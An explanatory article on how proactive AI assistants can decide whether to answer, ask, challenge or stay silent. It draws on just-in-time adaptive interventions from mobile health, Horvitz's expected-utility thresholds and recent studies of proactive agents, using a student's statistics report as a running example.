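# Learning when an AI assistant should answer, ask, challenge or stay silent

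## Choosing what kind of help to give, and when

Most work on AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude concerns what their messages contain, such as whether the facts are right or the code runs. But an assistant must also choose at each moment whether to give help, ask a question, dispute what the user has written, or send nothing. Researchers in mobile health, the field that delivers health support through phones and wearable sensors, have studied a similar choice for more than a decade, because many moments are bad times for a phone to urge someone to take a walk. Their concepts and methods are directly relevant to whether an AI assistant can learn to make this choice well.

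### One piece of knowledge, four intervention types

A student is writing a statistics report on sleep and exam marks, having surveyed 120 classmates and found that those who sleep longer tend to have higher marks. An AI assistant has access to the draft and to a record of when the student stops typing. Over a two-hour session, the student sometimes works steadily and sometimes gets stuck, deleting and retyping one sentence. Partway through, the student types, "Sleeping more raises exam marks."

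That sentence is stronger than the survey supports. Students with paid jobs may sleep less and have less time to study, so sleep and marks could be correlated even if sleep had no effect on marks. An assistant that can produce this explanation can use it in four ways, called *intervention types*.

To *answer* is to supply help or information, whether or not the user requested it. Here the assistant explains that the survey shows an association, mentions paid work as a possible cause of both, and offers a corrected sentence. To *ask* is to request information or a decision from the user before going further. The assistant asks whether the survey recorded who has a job and whether the assignment calls for a causal claim. To *challenge* is to contest the user's claim, plan or reasoning. The assistant objects that the data do not support the word "raises" and leaves the student to defend the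 word or change it. To *stay silent* is to send no message when the assistant could have sent one. The student may then catch the mistake while revising, the tutor may catch it, or it may go unnoticed.

An assistant can use a question to challenge a claim or to ask for information. "Are you sure that sleep raises marks?" is a challenge because it disputes the claim, while "Did you record who has a job?" is a request for something only the student knows. Silence counts as a choice only when the assistant could have sent a message, which it can't do if the student has closed it.

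The best type of help for the student depends on the moment as much as on the mistake. If the student is in the middle of a paragraph that is going well, an objection to one verb, even a correct one, may make them lose track of the rest. If they have spent ten minutes retyping the same sentence, perhaps because something about it feels wrong, they would probably welcome a question or an answer. And if they have just asked for more academic wording, polishing the sentence would leave the error in place, so a challenge may be more useful than what they requested.

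Most chatbots have sent messages only in reply to the user, so they have had little choice about when to help. In autumn 2026 three companies launched assistants with more *initiative*, meaning that the assistant decides whether, when and how to step in. On September 8 Meta announced Muse, which *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". Muse makes unprompted suggestions, and Meta says that during longer tasks it comes back to the user when something changes or when it needs approval. OpenAI followed on September 29 with dots, which *Introducing dots* calls "always-on agents". When the user is not working with a dot, it "looks for ways to help in the background", according to OpenAI as quoted in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026). On October 21 Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet to paying subscribers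 in the US through a waitlist. According to *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), Duet sends a short brief each morning and for the rest of the day messages the user "only when something needs your attention".

### Policies, rewards and messages that nobody requested

Anthropic's phrase about Duet, "only when something needs your attention," loosely describes a *policy*, which is a rule that maps the information available to the system at a given moment to an intervention type, or to a probability for each type. The probability of choosing type a given information s is usually written π(a | s), and for each s the four probabilities add up to 1. "After ten minutes without progress, ask with probability 0.7 and stay silent with probability 0.3" is a complete policy for that one situation. Anthropic's phrase leaves open the hard part, which is how to detect when something needs the user's attention.

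A designer can write a policy by hand, but a system that learns one from experience also needs a *reward*, a number that scores what followed each choice. In the student's case, the reward might be 1 if the student makes progress again within ten minutes and 0 if not, with a deduction if the student dismisses a message unread. The system learns by raising the probability of the types of help that brought higher rewards in similar situations.

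Much of the training that shapes today's assistants uses a reward with a narrower scope. A rater, who may be a person or another model, sees one request and two candidate replies and marks the better one. From many such judgments a reward model learns a score r(x, y) for reply y to request x, commonly by assuming that

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, and this has an awkward consequence. Suppose that silence is worth 0 and that two explanations of the sleep problem are worth 2 and 1. Raters will prefer the better explanation with probability σ(1), about 0.73. Now suppose that the student is in full flow and would rather have neither, so that the explanations are worth −3 and −4. The difference is still 1 and raters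 still prefer the better one with probability 0.73. If silence is never among the candidates, no number of these comparisons can distinguish a student who wanted a reply from one who did not.

Data of this kind also start from a request, so they include no moments when the student was typing without asking for help. And raters judge a reply when they read it, before the student has used it. A developer could fix part of this by adding silence as a candidate and showing raters the draft and where the student paused. Raters would still have to guess how an interruption felt to the student and whether the student could write the next report without help.

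### The just-in-time adaptive intervention

Unrequested messages have been an issue in mobile health from early on. The trial protocol *A Gambling Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention (GamblingLess: In-The-Moment)* distinguishes "pull" help, which people start when they feel they need support, from "push" help, where an algorithm decides when and how support arrives. A conventional chatbot gives pull help, while an assistant that objects to the student's sentence on its own initiative gives push help.

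The main framework for push help comes from Nahum-Shani and colleagues and describes the *just-in-time adaptive intervention* (JITAI), which adapts the type, amount and timing of support to a person's changing state and context. *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* uses "just-in-time" to mean the right type, timing or amount of support, and "adaptive" to mean repeatedly using changing information about the person to deliver it. A reminder sent at nine every morning, whatever the person's state, is neither just-in-time nor adaptive. *Suitability of just-in-time adaptive intervention in post-COVID-19-related symptoms* gives a typical example, in which someone trying to stop smoking gets a message about coping skills when stress is high and craving is rising.

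Two of a JITAI's six elements are goals, which the review protocol *Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions to Promote Behavioral Health* defines by their distance in time. The *distal outcome* is the long-term goal, such as not smoking a year from now. The *proximal outcome* is the short-term goal that a single piece of support is meant to change, such as getting through the next hour without a cigarette. The proximal outcome may be a mediator of the distal outcome, meaning a step on the causal path towards it, but this isn't guaranteed. A designer who picks a proximal outcome is relying on a theory of how the long-term change happens.

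*A Comparison of Methods for Testing and Implementing Community Health Interventions* describes the other four elements. A *decision point* is a moment when the system chooses what to do, such as just after the person has filled in a short questionnaire. The *intervention options* are the actions it can take at that moment, including doing nothing. They can differ in the kind of support, its source and the medium used to deliver it. A *tailoring variable* is information about the person or context that the choice depends on. It may be fixed, like age, or may change by the minute, like stress. *Decision rules* link the other three elements by specifying which option to offer, to whom and when.

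For the student and the statistics report, the elements might look like this.

| Element | In the student's session |
|---|---|
| Distal outcome | At the end of term the student can analyse and write up a new data set without help |
| Proximal outcome | Within ten minutes of the decision point, the student is making progress again or has corrected a faulty claim in their own words |
| Decision points | Every five minutes; also whenever the student sends a request or finishes a section |
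| Tailoring variables | Minutes since the draft last moved forward; whether a request is waiting; whether a finished section contains a claim that the data do not support; how much statistics the student has taken |
| Intervention options | Answer, ask, challenge, stay silent |
| Decision rule | If a request is waiting, answer it, or ask if the right answer depends on something only the student knows. Otherwise, if the student has just finished a section with an unsupported claim in it, challenge the claim. Otherwise, after ten minutes without progress, ask what is holding things up. In all other cases stay silent |

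The order of the conditions matters. Suppose the student types the sentence about sleep at minute 35, in the middle of a paragraph. The student has not asked for anything, the section is unfinished and the draft is growing, so under the rule the assistant stays silent despite the visible error. At minute 50 the student finishes the section, and the assistant challenges the claim. At minute 70 the draft has not changed for ten minutes because the student cannot decide between two kinds of graph, so the assistant asks a question. A different designer could reasonably send the correction at minute 35, because the student will otherwise base another page on the faulty claim. The framework does not settle which designer is right, but using it requires both to write down their assumptions, which can then be tested.

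The rule in the table is also cruder than it looks. The system infers that a student is stuck from a pause in typing, but the student may be thinking hard or taking a break. It also makes little use of the student's background, although a beginner and a final-year student might well need different help after the same pause.

### Design principles

The framework's advice is to choose the distal outcome first and then look for proximal outcomes that plausibly lead to it. For an AI assistant, choosing the proximal outcome is the easiest step to get wrong. If that outcome were only that the student is typing again, answering would beat the other types of help at almost every decision point, because a student who receives a finished sentence can paste it in and carry on, even without being able to write up the next data set. The second clause of the proximal outcome in the table therefore gives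 credit for a correction in the student's own words. This is harder to measure, and it also rests on a guess about how people learn statistics.

Decision points should occur roughly as often as the tailoring variables change in ways that matter. A student's level of training needs checking only once, but a student can get stuck and recover within fifteen minutes, so hourly checks of the draft would miss most of these episodes. The system can check often without interrupting the student if it reads information that is already available, such as the state of the document. If it has to ask, a message every five minutes would be the kind of interruption the design is meant to avoid. Health researchers face this problem too. Of the 62 JITAIs in the scoping review *Personalized interventions for behaviour change*, 55% relied solely on self-reports, and only 13 used passive monitoring alone.

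The tailoring variables are meant to identify one of two kinds of state. In a *state of vulnerability*, the person is susceptible to a bad outcome, like the smoker under stress or the student who, after twenty minutes on one sentence, is about to copy a paragraph without understanding it. In a *state of opportunity*, the person is susceptible to a change for the better. *Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions to Promote Behavioral Health* gives the example of a person with social anxiety disorder who is out among people, when an app might encourage them to approach someone. The student is in such a state just after finishing a section, when the reasoning is still fresh and no sentence is half-written. The distinction is useful because a system that monitors only for vulnerability will miss opportunities. In either state, whether a message helps also depends on availability (whether intervening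 is feasible, safe and acceptable) and receptivity (how able and willing the person is to take in and use support at that moment).

The last group of principles concerns burden. Every message takes time to read and interrupts what the person was doing, so good timing means maximizing impact "while minimizing unnecessary or ill-timed interventions", as the research platform m-Path's description puts it. In an example with invented but plausible numbers, a two-hour session has a decision point every five minutes, and the student is stuck at 4 of the 24 points and working steadily at the other 20. A pause detector catches 3 of the 4 stuck moments and wrongly flags 5 of the 20 steady ones. Although that is a fairly good detector, 5 of the 8 messages it triggers reach the student when they aren't needed. If the designer sets it to wait for a longer pause, it might catch 2 stuck moments and misfire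 once. The student then gets only 1 unnecessary message, but no help at 2 of the 4 stuck moments.

Which setting is better depends partly on how much harm an unwanted message does, both immediately and later. A person who receives too many starts to skim them, then ignores them, and may finally mute the app. The system then can't help at any later decision point, including those where its help would have mattered most. Nahum-Shani and colleagues single out adherence and retention as topics researchers need to understand better. The proximal outcome doesn't reflect the loss from muting, because it covers only the next ten minutes and the person may mute the app in week three. So a policy that picks the best-scoring type at every decision point can do worse over a term than one that passes up some good chances to help. This is the main reason to treat silence as an intervention option with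 its own value, which a designer can compare with the values of the other three.

### How well such interventions work

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, usually express effects as Hedges's g. This is the difference between the average outcomes of the intervention and control groups, divided by the standard deviation and corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one.

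*Effectiveness of just-in-time adaptive interventions for improving mental health* (von Lützow, Neuendorf and Scherr, 2025) estimates that these interventions have a small benefit. It covers 23 studies of depression, anxiety and well-being, published between 2018 and May 2025, with 2,563 participants in total. The 22 studies with usable control data gave an effect of g = 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26). If outcomes follow a bell curve, the average person in the intervention group did better than about 56% of the control group, compared with 50% if the intervention had no effect. Results were fairly consistent across studies, and removing one outlier barely changed the estimate.

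It is less clear what produced the 0.15 effect. The reviewers coded only 8 of the 23 interventions as JITAIs. The other 15 were ecological momentary interventions, which also reach people in daily life but adapt less and rely on simple triggers, in some cases a fixed time of day. The pooled figure therefore reflects the effect of support in the moment more than the effect of choosing the moment adaptively. The effect was significant compared with alternative interventions (g = 0.16, interval 0.03 to 0.29) but not compared with treatment as usual. An app may add little for people already in care, or seven trials may have been too few to show a small effect.

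The same data show some signs that the interventions were a burden. von Lützow and colleagues found problems with how people followed the intervention, mostly with adherence, in 19 of the 23 studies, and high dropout in three. They rated only one study as having a low risk of bias overall. Nine studies followed participants up, on average three months later, and effects were still detectable at one month and at three to six months. Interventions shorter than six weeks had more lasting effects (g = 0.71, interval 0.18 to 1.24), as one would expect if people tire of longer ones. However, the interval is wide, and the trials being compared differ in much besides their length.

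*Just-in-the-Moment Adaptive Interventions (JITAI)*, an earlier meta-analysis of 33 studies, reported far larger effects, with g = 1.65 against waiting lists (nine comparisons) and g = 0.89 against treatments that were not JITAIs (21 comparisons). If accurate, 1.65 would put the average participant above 95% of the people on the waiting list. Few psychological treatments have effects close to that size, so the figure more likely reflects some mixture of small early trials and weak comparisons. The two meta-analyses also pooled different outcomes, so the drop from 0.89 to 0.16 does not show that JITAIs have become worse. The lower figure is the safer guide to what a designer can expect, at least in mental health.

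Some reviewers have declined to pool results. Guan and colleagues (2026), who reviewed JITAIs for people aged 10 to 25, found the populations, content and methods of adaptation too varied to combine. Many studies were also not designed to settle the question. In *Personalized interventions for behaviour change*, 71% of the 62 JITAIs were being tested for feasibility, acceptability or usability.

The 2019 review *A systematic review of just-in-time adaptive interventions (JITAIs) to promote physical activity* called for comparing JITAIs with support that is not just-in-time, which would isolate the value of good timing. A comparison with a waiting list would not, because people on a waiting list miss out on the content as well as the timing. In the student's case, one group would get the assistant's questions and challenges when the decision rule calls for them, and another group would get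 the same number of equally good messages at random moments. If both groups wrote equally good reports at the end of term, the rule would have added nothing. Researchers can also randomize within one person at each decision point, as in *Microrandomized trials*, which also shows which parts of the rule are effective.

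## Acting, asking or staying silent under uncertainty

The decision rule for the student's session treats ten minutes without progress as a sure sign that the student is stuck. A more careful designer would estimate the probability that the student wants help and use it to weight the good and bad outcomes. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research showed how to do this in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), and designers of proactive assistants still start from his method.

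### One probability, two thresholds

Horvitz tested the idea in LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user would want to check the calendar or schedule an appointment. LookOut then either did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and tried to fill in an appointment. Horvitz calls this last option "action". For an AI assistant, acting includes answering as well as carrying out a task.

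Let p be the probability that the user has a particular goal, such as scheduling a meeting, given the evidence so far. The user either has the goal (G) or doesn't (¬G), and the system either acts or stays silent, so there are four possible outcomes. Each has a utility u, a number that expresses how good it is for the user. The expected utility (EU) of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

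EU(act) = p · u(act, G) + (1 − p) · u(act, ¬G)

EU(silent) = p · u(silent, G) + (1 − p) · u(silent, ¬G)

Plotted against p, these are two straight lines, and acting is the better choice to the right of the point where they cross. Setting them equal and solving for p gives the threshold

p* = c / (b + c),

where b = u(act, G) − u(silent, G) is the benefit of acting when the user wants it, and c = u(silent, ¬G) − u(act, ¬G) is the harm of acting when the user doesn't. If b and c are equal, the system should act whenever the goal is more likely than not. If unwanted action does nine times as much harm as wanted action does good, the system should act only when p is above 0.9.

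The Apple Watch's fall detection calls the emergency services after 60 seconds. If the call can save a life and a false alarm is only embarrassing, b is much larger than c and the threshold for calling should be low. *AI as Design Material*, a set of university lecture slides by Mutlu on Horvitz's rule, describes the threshold as high, which is an easy mistake to make. The watch also asks the wearer whether they are OK, and getting no reply makes it more likely that the fall was real.

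Asking adds a third line to the graph. When the user wants help, asking is usually worse than acting at once because it adds a step. When the user doesn't want help, a question usually bothers them less than an unwanted action. The line for asking is therefore flatter than the line for acting. If it passes above the point where the other two lines cross, there are two thresholds, one between silence and asking and one between asking and acting.

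Suppose that silence is worth 0 whether or not the student wants help. Acting is worth 1 if they do and −1 if they don't, and asking is worth 0.7 and −0.2. Then

EU(act) = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

EU(ask) = 0.7p − 0.2(1 − p) = 0.9p − 0.2

Asking beats silence when 0.9p − 0.2 is above 0, which happens when p is above 0.22. Acting beats asking when 2p − 1 is above 0.9p − 0.2, which happens when p is above 0.73. So the assistant stays silent below 0.22, asks between 0.22 and 0.73, and acts above 0.73. If it couldn't ask, it would switch from silence to acting at 0.5, where both are worth 0 and asking would be worth 0.25. If the harm from an unwanted question were 0.7 or more, asking would never be the best choice.

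If being stuck means wanting help, the pause detectors from the student's session show the value of being able to ask. When the sensitive detector fires, it is right 3 times in 8, so p is 0.375 and the assistant should ask. Asking all eight times is worth 3 × 0.7 − 5 × 0.2 = 1.1 in total, while acting all eight times is worth 3 − 5 = −2. The strict detector is right 2 times in 3, so asking all three times is worth 1.2 and acting all three times is worth 1. An assistant that can only act therefore needs the strict detector, but one that can ask does about equally well with either.

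The assistant is more reserved when interruptions do more harm, but which thresholds rise depends on which messages do the extra harm. In Horvitz's example, unwanted action is more harmful because the user is concentrating on something else. If unwanted questions and unwanted actions both do twice the harm, both thresholds rise. If every message, wanted or not, instead does an extra 0.2 of harm because the student has to stop and read it, only the lower threshold rises. This harm is the same for asking and acting, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. If it exceeds about 0.45, the assistant never asks and goes straight from silence to acting. The assistant is less reserved when the user is in a hurry, because silence then does harm if the user wants help, and a question causes a delay.

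| Situation | Silence (wanted help / didn't) | Ask | Act | Asks above | Acts above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0 / 0 | 0.7 / −0.2 | 1 / −1 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| Deep focus | 0 / 0 | 0.7 / −0.4 | 1 / −2 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Every message costs 0.2 | 0 / 0 | 0.5 / −0.4 | 0.8 / −1.2 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| In a hurry | −0.5 / 0 | 0.5 / −0.2 | 1 / −1 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

### What the rule takes for granted

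LookOut had default utilities, but users could replace them or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that setting a threshold still implies a judgement about utilities. Someone who tells a system to act only above a probability of 0.9 has in effect decided that unwanted action is nine times as bad as wanted action is good.

A newer approach uses simulation to estimate the consequences of each action. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), which covers AI agents that use software tools, tries each available action from the same saved point in a task and records whether the task succeeded, what the interactions cost and whether there was a critical error. A controller then learns to predict those outcomes. Running each action only once can rank the actions wrongly, because chance affects the results. The method also requires returning to the same point repeatedly, which is impossible with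 a student. To decide whether to ask a question, *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) weighs the expected gain from the user's reply against the effort of giving it.

Even with good predictions, someone has to decide how much interruption a success is worth. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) proposes a utility that sums the immediate benefit to the task and a long-term benefit that the user endorses, then subtracts penalties for interrupting, asking, carrying out the action and using private information. Designers should fix the weights in advance or report the terms separately. The paper also warns against automatically maximizing acceptance or engagement, which are easy to measure but may not reflect what is good for the user.

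Interruptions are also more disruptive at some moments than at others. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites estimates that programmers take 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study with 229 interventions, programmers were most receptive just after finishing a piece of work and often found interventions in the middle of a task disruptive. A single fixed penalty for interrupting would be wrong at both kinds of moment.

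It is hard to detect when an offer of help would be disruptive. The system in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) withholds suggestions when a programmer is typing fast, making many corrections or facing many errors, on the assumption that they don't want to be interrupted. Yet in the student's session, deleting and retyping a sentence was a reason to offer help. Someone making frequent corrections may be both more likely to want help and more disrupted by an offer of it.

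Horvitz's calculation also covers only the current moment, so it leaves out the later loss if the user mutes the assistant. Suppose that each unwanted message, whether a question or an action, adds a 2% chance that the student mutes the assistant for the rest of the term, and that the help they would then miss is worth 20. This adds an expected loss of 0.4 per unwanted message, which raises the loss from an unwanted question from 0.2 to 0.6 and the threshold for asking from 0.22 to 0.46. Staying silent can also have benefits, because an assistant that waits another minute may see the student start typing again and avoid a needless question.

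An assistant that considers only p won't challenge a student who is confident and wrong, because that student doesn't want help. It also has to estimate q, the probability that the claim is wrong, and the probability that the student means to keep the sentence, which may be a placeholder. Suppose a challenge is worth 1 if the claim is wrong and the student means to keep it, and −1 otherwise. If the assistant is 90% sure of the error and 50% sure that the sentence will stay, and the two are independent, the chance of both is 45%. That is below the threshold of 50%, so the assistant should wait, at least until the student finishes the section.

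### Training a model to time its actions

Current systems rarely compute these quantities explicitly. *ProActor* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2026) uses examples and rewards to train a language model to judge timing. The model follows a conversation between a professional and a client, such as a customer-support call. After each turn, it proposes software actions, such as opening the client's account, and marks each one as pending or ready. The reward covers only these proposals, so the model learns when to act and when to wait, but not when to ask.

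An action often has several good moments, so it is a mistake to train a model to copy only one of them. Ding and colleagues therefore used another model, GPT-4.1-mini, to label each full conversation, marking every turn at which an action would have been useful and ready to carry out. The labelling model missed 1.3% of the times the human agent pulled up an account when it was given the whole conversation, but 45.5% when it was given no later turns.

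Even with hindsight, 47% of the action windows it marked were for actions the human agent never took. Some of these may be good ideas the agent missed and others errors, but the labels don't distinguish them.

The researchers built two datasets this way. ABCD+ has 7,042 customer-support conversations averaging 21 turns. These are the 70% of a larger set whose labels agreed well enough with the agents' actions. Home Loan has 968 mortgage consultations averaging 47 turns, with no record of the actions taken.

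One part of the reward measures how closely the proposed actions and their details match the labels. The other comes from a language-model judge, which compares several attempts at the same turn and scores each from 0 to 1. Its instructions give extra credit for marking an action as ready at the earliest relevant turn, less credit as the delay grows, and deductions for false alarms and missed opportunities. The main version of ProActor combines the two:

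R = (1 − λ) · R_match + λ · R_judge,

with λ rising from 0 to 0.3 during training. The model makes several attempts at each turn, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. Ding and colleagues reward each turn separately because a single score for a conversation of 20 or more turns gives little indication of which decisions were good.

This formula contains no utilities, but λ serves a similar purpose. When the researchers raised its maximum, training pushed the model harder towards acting early, but also towards more false triggers. Choosing λ, much like choosing p*, therefore means deciding how many false triggers to accept in exchange for earlier action.

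The results depend on the dataset. The table gives the paper's overall score, which combines timing and agreement with the labels. It also gives the false-trigger rate, which is the share of actions marked ready that are not among the labelled ones.

| Model | ABCD+ score | ABCD+ false triggers | Home Loan score | Home Loan false triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProActor, judge's reward only | 0.729 | 7.1% | 0.560 | 3.6% |
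| ProActor, combined reward | 0.684 | 10.9% | 0.623 | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 0.632 | 4.8% | 0.704 | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 0.622 | 2.5% | 0.730 | 0.01% |

On ABCD+, the two versions of ProActor came first and second, which is impressive for a model with 14 billion parameters, although newer models have since replaced all the larger ones in the comparison. Ordinary fine-tuning on the labels did worst, scoring 0.170, which fits the argument against copying a single moment. On Home Loan, the better version of ProActor came fourth. On both datasets, both versions had more false triggers than the two general models in the table.

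The scoring also favours eager systems. The overall score rises with the share of actions marked "ready", and the timing measure gives full credit to any proposal made before the labelled window closes, however early. This may partly explain ProActor's lead on ABCD+. No professional used the system during a live call, so the results do not show whether its proposals would help or distract one.

### Prompting a model to weigh the options

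In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) instead rely on a detailed prompt for SpotMe, a browser extension. SpotMe follows a person exploring a public dashboard of data on fatal police use of force in the United States. Every 15 seconds, it sends GPT-5.4 the last 30 seconds of activity as ten screenshots, a log of mouse and keyboard use, and a transcript of the person's speech. The model then chooses Silence, Ask or Assist.

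The prompt has the model first describe the situation and then look for one specific contribution it could make. If it finds none, it stays silent. Otherwise it considers how strong the evidence is, how much the contribution would help, what would happen if it stayed silent, and what harm stepping in would do if it had misread the situation or the person didn't want help. These four factors correspond closely to Horvitz's p, u(act, G), u(silent, G) and u(act, ¬G), but in words instead of numbers. If the model decides to step in, it asks a short question when the answer could settle a specific uncertainty, and assists when it already has the information it needs.

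In the paper's main example, a user says that 70% of the incidents involved Black people, but the chart shows 35%. SpotMe corrects the user at once. This is an easy case for a challenge because the chart shows whether the user is wrong.

Reasoning in words lets the model consider circumstances for which no designer would have thought to set a utility, but it leaves no thresholds to inspect. The weight the model gives to interruption may vary greatly from one moment to the next, and its explanation is written for the user rather than being a record of how it reached the decision.

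Before building SpotMe, Khan and colleagues ran a study with 14 people in which a researcher posed as the AI. The researcher watched each participant's screen, listened to them think aloud and sent messages through Zoom's chat. Participants took up 38 of the 70 unrequested messages, or 54%. The other 32 were often badly timed or unwelcome, or should have been questions.

The 54% measures a human's judgement, not SpotMe's, and people may take up a message that wasn't the best one to send. But if uptake roughly measures whether people wanted help, an attentive human who could hear them thinking aloud was right about half the time. With the utilities from the worked example, that is well inside the range where asking is best. An assistant that sees only a document will probably have less information.

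### Letting users limit initiative

If designers can't know how disruptive an interruption will be for a particular person, they can let that person decide how much the assistant may do. SpotMe has a setting that limits this. At the Ask level it never assists without asking, and at the Silence level it sends nothing unless the user addresses it directly. Users can also choose which kinds of help it may offer and switch off its access to the screen, speech, or mouse and keyboard.

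This kind of ceiling is simpler than LookOut's adjustable thresholds, but it can lose value when the evidence is strong. At p = 0.9 in the worked example, asking is worth 0.61 and acting 0.80.

Khan and colleagues tested these controls with 16 people in sessions of about 90 minutes. Participants used SpotMe, reviewed a log of its decisions, including some to stay silent, and then chose their settings. Seven chose Assist, four Ask and two Silence, while three said their choice would depend on the situation. Nine kept all the perception switches on, and four of those nine limited SpotMe to Ask or Silence. One participant wanted it to keep observing silently so that it would already have the context when asked for help. Limiting what an assistant says is therefore different from limiting what it observes, though many products offer a single setting for how proactive the assistant should be.

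Participants' reasons for their choices reflect different utilities. One who chose Assist thought that answering a question every time would be "tedious and annoying", and preferred to ignore unwanted help. Others chose Ask because they wanted to finish a thought first. One of the two who chose Silence strongly disliked unwanted help but still wanted SpotMe to speak up if they were completely misinterpreting the data. The settings did not allow this exception.

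All 16 participants agreed that seeing SpotMe's log of silent decisions helped them understand how it worked. Three had thought it was silent because it was lagging or waiting to be asked, until they read its reasons. But five disputed at least one decision or part of its justification. Another drawback of showing the decisions was that two participants began to change how they clicked or phrased things so that SpotMe would understand them.

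*Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) also gave users control over timing. For one week, 16 employees of a large software company wrote with AI "partners" they had set up themselves. Each partner had a role, such as finding evidence or questioning an argument. It also had one or more triggers (a pause, the end of a sentence or a selection of text) and a condition in ordinary language, such as "when my language is too casual". When a trigger occurred, a language model checked the conditions and activated at most two partners. A small tag then appeared beside the text and faded after 15 seconds if the writer ignored it.

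The partners stepped in 1,100 times over 66 sessions averaging 17 minutes, or about once a minute. Writers ignored 58% of the tags, yet rated the timeliness of the support 7.9 out of 10 on average, probably because ignoring a tag took almost no effort. If an unwanted tag carries a penalty of 0.02 instead of the 0.2 assumed for an unwanted question, and a wanted one is still worth 0.7, showing it is worthwhile whenever p is above about 0.03. It may be simpler to make interruptions easy to ignore than to predict exactly when someone wants one.

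| Trigger | Tags shown | Ignored | Opened only | Opened, then asked the AI to edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 660 | 64% | 23% | 12% |
| End of sentence | 295 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Text selected | 145 | 35% | 10% | 54% |

Pauses were the most common trigger but the least reliable, because a writer who stops typing, like the student, may only be thinking. A person who selects a passage has usually decided to do something with it. So the table shows that selection is better evidence that a writer wants help, but not that help given then is more useful. The logs also don't record times when help should have come but didn't, and one writer recalled a moment when a partner should have appeared and none did.

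Of the nine people who kept perception on, four let the assistant watch everything but limited what it could say. This shows that some users want such an arrangement, and their explanations of why can guide designers, but the sample is too small to show how many users want it. Even if the nine had been a random sample of users who keep perception on, the result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 14% to 79%. The participants also made the choice on a researcher's computer at the end of one session.

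The week of writing reflects everyday use better, but all 16 writers already used AI for writing at least weekly, and no comparison group wrote without the partners. Zhang and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about writing quality or learning. To find out whether a suggestion at a pause improves the writing, researchers would have to randomly decide at each pause whether to show one.

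## Availability and receptivity

In the week-long writing study by Zhang and colleagues, writers opened about a third of the tags that appeared when they paused. Opening a tag shows that the writer noticed it and was willing to read it, but does not show that the writer needed help or that the text improved. These are easy to confuse, so a designer should ask four separate questions at each decision point. May the system intervene now (availability)? Will the person notice the message and engage with it (receptivity)? Does the person need help, because of a state of vulnerability or opportunity? Will the help lead to a better result than silence (the causal effect)?

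Any two of these questions can have different answers, as the student's statistics report shows.

| Yes | No | The student's situation |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Receptive | Nothing rules out a message, but the student is in mid-sentence and closes whatever appears |
| Needs help | Available | The student can't decide between two graphs and is still thinking about them while driving home |
| Available | Helped | Nothing rules out a message, but the student worked out the point about paid jobs a minute ago |
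| Receptive | Needs help | The student has finished a sound section and is reading messages to put off the next one |
| Receptive | Helped | The student opens every message, pastes in the corrected sentence and learns nothing |
| Needs help | Helped | The student is stuck at 2 a.m. and needs sleep more than another explanation |

A student who opens every message but learns nothing is the hardest case to spot, because the assistant looks successful when judged by a log of opened messages.

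### Availability comes before the choice

A person's need for help can be high when intervening isn't feasible, safe and acceptable. Driving is the standard example. Someone who has sat in a car for two hours may well need to move, but they can't act on a prompt to take a walk, and Mishra, Künzler and colleagues (2020) warn in *Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions in the Natural Environment* that delivering one could be dangerous. In *Exploring the State-of-Receptivity for mHealth Interventions*, Künzler, Mishra and colleagues imagine a woman with an anxiety disorder who has to give a presentation. An app could offer her calming advice beforehand or perhaps afterwards, but certainly not on the screen while she is speaking.

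For an assistant on a laptop, feasibility and acceptability matter more often than safety. The student may have closed the assistant or be taking a timed exam that forbids help. Some users find any unrequested help unacceptable. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 330 Chinese secondary-school students what an AI maths tutor should do if it could detect that they were stuck. Small hints first, with stronger help if necessary, were the choice of 52%, while 20% welcomed proactive reminders or help and 24% wanted help only on request. An assistant that respects this last preference has to treat those students as unavailable until they ask for help.

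The same survey suggests that acceptability depends on what the assistant monitors. About 75% of the students would let a tutor use their problem-solving steps and 55% the time they had been stuck, but only 35% would let it use data on whether they were paying attention. Most students (74%) wanted help when stuck midway through a problem, but only 23% wanted it when distracted, so a pause detector would need to tell the two apart. That may require the attention data that most students would rather not share. Students might choose differently after using such a tutor.

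The system must determine whether the user is available before it chooses an intervention type, using only information that the choice cannot affect. One reason is safety. If the system treated driving as a penalty in a utility calculation, a large enough expected benefit could lead it to interrupt a driver.

The other reason is statistical. Suppose a student is fresh at 100 decision points and tired at another 100, and makes progress after 80% of the first and 20% of the second, whatever the assistant does. The assistant tosses a coin at each point to decide whether to send a message, and sends 50 when the student is fresh and 50 when the student is tired. The student opens the first 50 and ignores the rest. Progress follows 50% of the messages and 50% of the silences, so the data correctly show no effect. Now suppose the designer decides afterwards that a student who ignored a message must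 have been unavailable, and drops those 50 points. Progress follows 80% of the remaining messages but 50% of the silences, so the useless messages appear to raise progress by 30 percentage points. The designer can't drop the matching silences, because nobody knows at which of them the student would have ignored a message.

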